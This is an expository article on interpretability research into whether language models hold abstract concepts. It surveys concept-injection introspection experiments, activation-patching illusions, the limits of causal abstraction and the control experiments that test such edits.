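Nobody can yet predict which tasks the ablation will impair. Picking the odd one out and completing an analogy both require comparing ideas, but only performance on analogies fell. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet Claude's trivia scores fell below Haiku's. The researchers suggest that a task could count as automatic if it does not need the J-space. This is workable, but it makes the claim that automatic tasks survive the ablation true by definition. To test the claim, someone would have to classify new tasks before running the ablation.

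## Injecting a concept and asking the model about it

The ablations and swaps in Claude mostly altered concepts that came from the text or from Claude's own work on it. Researchers can also add a concept unrelated to the text. If they add "bread" to the activations while a model reads a question that never mentions bread, anything the model then does correctly with the concept must depend on its activations, not on matching words in the prompt.

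A model naming the injected concept is weak evidence, because steering it with a "bread" direction makes it more likely to say "bread". A better test is to ask the model a question to which "bread" is not the answer.

### A question about injected thoughts

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised such a test for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He chose 50 words at random. For each one, he recorded Claude's activations just before its reply to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get the concept's vector. He told Claude that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to Claude's activations from just before this question until the end of its answer.

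To pass a trial, Claude had to give a coherent answer, say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect an injected thought. VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as calling the experiments "kind of on hard mode" because Claude hadn't been trained on the task.

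The "yes" is more interesting than the name, because a bread vector has no obvious reason to promote it. Lindsey checked some simpler explanations:

- He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no". Claude did not say "yes" more often.
- Claude might have said "yes" just to get a chance to talk about bread. He therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections.
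- He tried random vectors. These had to be about four times as strong before Claude noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100.

In another experiment, he forced Claude to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept "bread" into the activations before the forced word, Claude more often said that it had meant it, and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. Claude apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

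### Noticing without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test on two large open models with 821 concepts.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
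| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These models usually guessed common, concrete things unrelated to the injected concept, whereas a model that partly recognised "justice" might guess "court". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. On their account, a model names the right concept only because steering makes it more likely to produce that word.

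They tested this in three further ways:

- They made the model say the concept's name before they asked the question. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before its guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came after as many as 43, as if steering needed time to overcome "apple".

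Even the detection results need careful interpretation, because at many layers Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layer, it claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is real.

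In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Soon after the injection, some sparse features respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of later ones. The model uses largely separate mechanisms to name the concept.

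Detection in Gemma also involves more than a push towards "yes" along one direction. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them, first as A − B and then as B − A. If only one direction mattered, at most one of these could trigger a "yes", but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

These results make Lindsey's main test weaker evidence of abstraction. Whether the model says "yes" may depend very little on which concept he injected, and the model may name the concept only because steering makes that word more likely.

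### Conflicting results

An independent researcher also tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials. Weak injections did not bring out the concept, and strong ones turned the text into nonsense. The researcher suspected that the ability comes from Anthropic's training methods.

The difference in layers could explain much of the apparent conflict with Lederman and Mahowald, who tested the same model. The independent researcher ran the 400 trials at layer 84, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald had their best results at layer 30, and at layer 80 Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of its coherent answers. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes, and the independent researcher applied a stricter standard. The researcher also used a compressed version of the model and only two concepts, "love" and "all caps".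 The failure is therefore better evidence that the effect is fragile than that Llama lacks it.

Another group tested the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and found that injections made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. This bias fully explained its apparent success at detecting the injections.

A model may also detect an injection but deny it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights earlier in the conversation. The model's sensitivity to injections was 0.3% at first. It rose to 39.9% when the researchers added an accurate explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers also carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, out of a possible 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald object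 that steering could make the model more likely to name the right concept without recognising it.

Training seems to account for part of the denial. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having internal states, so they removed the direction linked to refusing requests from Gemma's activations. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. But accurate detection also requires some assistant training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

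In *LLM Introspection*, a review published in December, Shiller (2026) reran existing tests on many models and called the results "fairly messy". He argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Outsiders can't examine the models that are the most plausible candidates for real introspection, so he thinks researchers at the companies must show that their models are different.

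### The part of a concept that Claude reports

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined which part of a concept a report depends on. The researchers extended the experiment in which Claude silently chose "Soccer" and a swap made it answer "Rugby", using fourteen categories and replacing Claude's choice with an item that was not already among its ten most likely answers.

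| What the researchers swapped | New item among Claude's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions | 88% |
| The J-space part of each concept's vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its original values | 0% |

With changes of equal size, the J-space part accounted for nearly all of the effect, though it typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But the answer in this test is always the swapped-in word, so the test is weaker evidence of abstraction than the swap of "spider" for "ant".

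A variant of Lindsey's test shows that an injected concept doesn't necessarily make a model inclined to say its name throughout a reply. The researchers wrote the start of Claude's reply, which claimed that it had detected a thought, and let Claude name the thought. Without an injection, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected "lightning" only while Claude read the question, it named lightning at the right point in its reply and was not inclined to say the word earlier. Across 100 concepts, Claude reported the injected one in most trials. It seems to have retrieved the concept when it reached the point of naming the thought. Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection, this result doesn't show that Claude noticed anything.

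### Learning a rule from injected concepts

A 2026 study avoided the problem with naming by never asking the model to name the concept. It tested five open models: Gemma 4 31B and two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3. Each prompt was a series of short exchanges, with the correct answer filled in for every message except the last. The researchers injected a concept while the model read each message. The model had to work out how the answers depended on the injections, then apply that rule to a new injection. This resembles learning "give the opposite" from pairs of words, except that the examples differ in the vectors the researchers added to the activations.

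| Task | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the injection's strength | "Low", "medium" or "high" | Gemma and the larger Qwen were nearly perfect |
| Judge the layer | "Early", "middle" or "late" | Gemma and the larger Qwen were nearly perfect, and all five models beat chance |
| Add two numbers | The sum, or double the sum if the model senses a particular emotion | Gemma and the larger Qwen did best, while examples did not help the smaller OLMo |
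| Summarise a numbered amendment to the US constitution | That amendment, or the next one if the model senses a particular emotion | Only Gemma was clearly above the baseline |

The same injection can be mild for one model and ruinous for another, so the researchers set the strength separately for each model, concept and layer. They changed the activation h to

h + mτ‖h‖v,

where v is the concept's direction, with length 1. The threshold τ is the largest injection, relative to the length of h, at which the model could still do simple sums, and m is the strength being tested. If τ is 0.4 and m is 0.5, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation. They also used ten wordings of each task.

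In the strength and layer tasks, the final concept never appeared in the examples. For instance, a model might be given an injection of "cat" labelled "high" and one of "dog" labelled "medium", then have to label an injection of "bread". Gemma and the larger Qwen also gave sensible labels for strengths between and beyond those in the examples, and Qwen did much the same for new layers, so they had learned something more general than the examples themselves. But the correct label doesn't depend on what the concept means. A model could solve the strength task by detecting how disturbed its activations are, a cue much like the anomaly signal that Lederman and Mahowald describe.

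The emotion tasks are better evidence about concepts because the correct answer depends on which emotion is injected. Suppose the model is asked about the 12th Amendment but is instructed to move on to the next amendment if it senses anger. With no injection, it should describe how the United States elects its president. With "anger" injected, it should say that the 13th Amendment abolished slavery. With "joy", it should stay with the 12th, so noticing that something is unusual isn't enough to get the answers right. An urge to say "anger" wouldn't help either.

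For anger, Gemma almost solved this task once it had seen examples. It also had some success without examples, which means it connected the word "anger" in the instructions to a vector in its activations. If it had succeeded only with examples, it might just have matched the new activation to earlier ones.

The ability was inconsistent, however. Gemma did well with anger, joy, sadness and love but poorly with fear and disgust, and the other four models were near or below chance on the amendments. The vectors also came from each model's own descriptions of the emotion, so an injection may be similar to adding the word "anger" to the message. Even then, the model would have to use the word as a condition for choosing an amendment.

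### Using a concept and knowing about it

Gemma could follow the rule about anger without detecting anything about its own activations. It might treat the injection as a property of the message, as a person can hear that a caller is angry without thinking about their own mind. So testing whether a model can use an injected concept doesn't test whether it can detect that the concept is in its activations.

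Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The model must have access to something its input doesn't reveal, and it must represent its own state as well as the task. They found that models could not reliably tell an internal injection from a change to the input, so their success at detecting injections may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. They also re-examined a test in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well.

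In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue for a similar standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives a model more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it is having a thought, and acknowledges that he has not shown this directly. Standards for human introspection are no more settled. Some scholars consider it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

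Lindsey found some evidence that Claude can distinguish injected concepts from the text it reads. He injected the concept "bread" while Claude read an unrelated sentence. Claude could often both repeat the sentence accurately when asked for the text and name bread when asked what word it was thinking of. He attributes this to different parts of the model retrieving the sentence and the concept, which need not involve much self-knowledge.

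The dispute over introspection matters less for the question of abstraction. A model that confuses an injected "anger" with an angry message fails Singh and colleagues' test, but it may do so because it represents both in the same way. An abstract concept of anger should have the same representation whether it comes from a shouted insult, a cold letter or a researcher's vector.

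## What changing an activation can and cannot prove

If researchers change an activation and the answer changes, they know that the edit caused the new answer, but not yet whether the model relies on the same information without the edit. Several objections are based on this uncertainty, and they apply to the Othello experiments as much as to those on Claude.

### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can succeed by activating a part of the model that is normally idle. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives two conditions for a patch along one direction to change an answer. The direction's strength must differ between the two prompts, and changing it must be able to affect the output. A single direction can meet these conditions through two unrelated parts, one for each condition.

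Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

The third number copies x to the output. The first also holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5, where the activation is (5, 0, 5), into a run with input 1, where it is (1, 0, 1). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output, 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes the first two numbers, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch works because it transfers the difference between the runs from the first number to the second, which the network does not otherwise use. Someone who saw only the outputs would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input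 to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. If a prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. They searched for a direction that carries this information both inside the MLP of layer 8, which seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired answers. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

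| What the researchers patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP computes 3,072 numbers but compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it can't affect anything later. Most of the patch's effect depended on those dimensions. When the researchers patched the residual stream instead, removing the part of the direction that the task's main attention heads don't read made little difference. They even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

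The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing did not find them. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL is nearly equivalent to a change along one direction of this kind. That change had almost no effect without its disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider these cases ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. They also applied the test to the third number in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier. When they kept only the part of its direction that can affect the output, the patch raised the output from 1 to just 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this number.

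That calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, gives an output of 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. The output depends on only one direction in this network, so both candidates point the same way once their disconnected parts are removed. The network shows how the problem can arise, but it is too simple to show whether the test detects it.

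Wu and colleagues' other criticisms are stronger. The MLP patch changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2% of trials, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. A preference can fall by half without any visible effect, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect still matters, because models often spread a signal over several components, and three components with effects this large would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction for a fact came from training on a single pair of facts, so it may represent no more than "give this answer".

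In practice, researchers can follow both groups' advice. They should train a direction on many examples and test it on others. They should preferably edit the residual stream, because everything a model computes at a token passes through it, and then check which components write to the direction and read from it. The edits in Othello-GPT and Claude were mostly of this safer kind, changing the residual stream along directions that nobody had trained to produce the answers being tested. The label on a direction could still be wrong. For example, a rival explanation of Claude's two-step answers is that swapping two countries also swaps their capitals.

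### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers often want to show that a model follows a particular procedure, as well as that it uses a particular concept. The standard way to make this precise is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose as an account of what it means for any system to carry out a computation. It requires a translation τ from the states of the network to the variables of a simpler algorithm, and a translation ω from changes in one to changes in the other, such that

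τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i).

In one task, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For A A, B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". If the first result is replaced with the first result from another input, D E, F F, both results are now "no match", so the algorithm outputs "yes". If the network also outputs "yes" after the corresponding patch, that is evidence that it uses this algorithm. The share of such trials in which the two outputs agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

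Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that this score checks only the algorithm's answer, not its inner steps, so different algorithms can fit equally well. An example from Geiger and colleagues applies directly to the two pairs. A circuit can be described as storing whether each pair matches, or as storing whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is. Any two of these three facts determine the third, so each description translates exactly into the other.

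Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more serious problem. To patch one variable, a researcher first converts the activation h into new coordinates with an invertible function φ, replaces some of them with values from another run, and converts back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some coordinates replaced).

If φ is a rotation, this is patching along directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation would produce each possible answer. The function can then act much like a lookup table from the activation for each input to an activation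 that produces the algorithm's answer, so the algorithm can fit even if the network doesn't follow it at all.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. Using sentences like the one about Mary and John, they trained flexible maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The maps achieved 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The maps also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely.

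One remedy is therefore to allow only linear maps, as Muratore and Mathis do for this reason. Most of the edits in earlier sections were also linear. Swapping the strengths of two directions chosen beforehand leaves very little to fit. The first Othello edits relied on nonlinear probes, but Nanda and colleagues later got equally good results by adding directions. The objection applies more strongly to the small networks that Maraia and colleagues trained to turn ordinary arguments into abstract ones.

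Some concepts may not be linear, so allowing only linear maps could miss them, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Their results suggest a second remedy, which is to test a map on inputs unlike its training data. When they tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it failed. A lookup table would fail in the same way, whereas a map that captured how the model represents the order of two names should work for any names. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to study which computation a system carries out. Philosophers had faced a similar difficulty with early definitions of computation, which required only some mapping between a physical system's states and a program's. Critics argued that this made it trivially easy for a system to count as running a program.

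### Structure in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the many statistical tests, the scan appeared to show brain activity. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to this experiment. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models and the effective direction in an MLP with random weights are similar warnings.

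Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input a different activation, so even an untrained network contains information about its input. A flexible enough method can compute the answer from these activations itself, which makes it look as if the network did the computation. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model and treating only the difference between the two results as evidence of something learned.

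The control can reverse a conclusion. Vafa and colleagues trained a model further on labelled Othello boards. Without the control, that model might have seemed to use the board, but an untrained model did just as well. The probes that read the board from Othello-GPT, by contrast, easily passed this test.

An untrained copy of the model is a less useful control for a swap such as "spider" to "ant", because it doesn't produce the correct number of legs for a spider even before the swap. Random directions of the same size are a better control, and they rarely produce the answer for "ant".

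### Activations that no text produces

In the tiny network, the patched activation (3, 2, 1) could never occur in an ordinary run, because the second number is always 0. Patching along a direction combines parts of two genuine activations, and the model may never have produced that combination before. Steering can move an activation even further from its normal range. The model's response may then show how it handles unusual activations but little about how it handles text.

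An unusual activation can still provide good evidence if the researchers predicted a specific result that damage would not produce. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues deliberately created boards that no game could reach, and the model still predicted the moves that were legal on those boards. Random disruption would be very unlikely to produce exactly those moves.

General changes in behaviour are harder to interpret. Strong steering towards "blissful", for example, seems to have made Claude misunderstand some of the activities it was choosing between. Researchers can reduce this risk by trying several strengths, checking unrelated tasks, and keeping edits about as large as the differences between ordinary runs. Muratore and Mathis give another reason to use linear edits, which is that their size is easy to measure and compare with those differences.

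### Edits that fail

Many published edits worked in the few models their inventors tried. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. On eleven tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, they compared each model's accuracy with a vector to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

| Accuracy recovered, compared with five examples | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, tuned | Task vectors |
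|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 47% of cases | 76% | 69% |
| More than 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |

Each case is one model on one task. Tuning meant searching over the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads, and the best settings varied widely. Translation out of English was often hard to steer. For country capitals in one Mistral model, function vectors built from fewer than 128 heads did not work, and performance kept improving until the vector included half of the model's heads. This conflicts with the idea behind function vectors, that a few heads carry the rule.

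These results count against any general claim that models store a rule in a small, easily found place. They don't show that the models lack the rule, since every model could follow it at least to some degree when given examples. They also make the successes harder to generalise. A result from GPT-J or Claude is evidence about that model, and researchers need to repeat it in other models before drawing conclusions about language models in general.

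Ablations can fail for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which researchers disabled one component and later, normally inactive components took over. GPT-2 Small has such backup heads for the task with Mary and John. An experimenter who disabled only the main heads might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need them.

This compensation makes a concept look less important than it is, so it can't explain why an ablation does serious damage. Researchers can find out how much later components compensate by holding them at their original values. Anthropic did something similar when it prevented Claude's J-space from rebuilding a swapped concept. Researchers can also disable the main and backup components together, although this increases the risk of general damage.

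### A stricter test on grammar

Researchers can also decide what pattern of results a real concept should produce, and accept the concept only if the whole pattern appears. Hardy and Padó (2026) used this approach in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* to test whether models contain features that detect grammatical errors and make the sentences containing them less likely.

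They used pairs of sentences that differ minimally, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 kinds of grammatical phenomenon. In six models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, they picked out the sparse features that were most active on the ungrammatical sentences and ablated them. As a control, they ablated an equal number of randomly chosen features. They accepted a set of features as an error detector only if it met three conditions at the same layer:

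1. Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, and does so more than removing random features.
2. Removing it leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
3. Removing it helps ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, again compared with random features.

Only one of the 13 phenomena clearly met all three conditions in GPT-2, and none did in the other five models. Testing only the first condition would have suggested much more success, since between 6 and 13 phenomena clearly met it, depending on the model. Even the one success in GPT-2 is doubtful, because when the researchers broke down the GPT-2 results using a different rule for choosing the layer, none of the 13 met the second condition. They also found no feature that worked for every kind of error.

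In a test of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the average log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Removing random features lowered the average for ungrammatical sentences by 0.02. The features apparently affected the probability GPT-2 assigned to sentences in general. The results for ungrammatical sentences alone would have suggested that the features detected errors.

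All six models still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 74–80% of pairs, so their predictions clearly reflect a good deal of grammar. Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have picked the wrong features, that sparse autoencoders may not isolate the right ones, or that detection may be spread across several layers. A simpler possibility is that a model needs no separate detector, because predicting the correct verb form already gives the wrong one a low probability. The experiment is strong evidence against one proposed mechanism, and it shows that a single random control could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

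### Orderly concepts in a disorderly model

An edit that passes every control still reveals only one part of a model, and the rest might be much less tidy. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if a network handles one idea with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with one another.

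Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some of these networks evolved on a website as people repeatedly chose the images they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures but were organised differently inside. In an evolved network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth. In a conventionally trained one, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. So a correct output reveals little about how well a network is organised.

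Results from these networks may not carry over to language models. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing from a reusable representation of a mouth, but a language model is trained on many texts that involve the same concept, so it can benefit from reusing one representation. Some evidence in earlier sections does show such reuse. Llama uses many of the same neurons to add numbers and to count months, and several models use the same concept for equivalent words in different languages. Other evidence fits the hypothesis quite well. Othello-GPT has separate rules for different parts of the board, and the function vectors that make a model give antonyms differ depending on the question's format.

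One successful swap can't show that a model uses the same representation of a concept everywhere, because the model could have one representation of France for questions about capitals and another for questions about food. Researchers have to test the same edit on many kinds of question. In the larger test of this kind on Claude, the swap worked in fewer than half the trials. That is still too often for the representations to be completely separate, but the failures could mean that they are partly separate, that some edits were too weak, or both.

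Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz take a middle position in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge connects descriptions in several languages with photographs.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as when a model links Michael Jordan to basketball or updates an Othello board.
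- Principled understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that explains them.

For the third kind, they point to grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, it suddenly improves on new examples and, by some measures, becomes simpler at the same time, as one would expect if it had learned a rule and no longer needed the memorised cases.

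But Beckmann and Queloz also argue that models remain very different from people, because they run many mechanisms in parallel. A model can have a general rule for a problem and use shallow shortcuts alongside it. Claude's two routes to 36 + 59 and Othello-GPT's use of simpler cues late in the game are mild examples. On this view, researchers who find a shortcut can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, and even if they find the concept, they can't assume the model will rely on it next time. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no verdict on whether language models understand.
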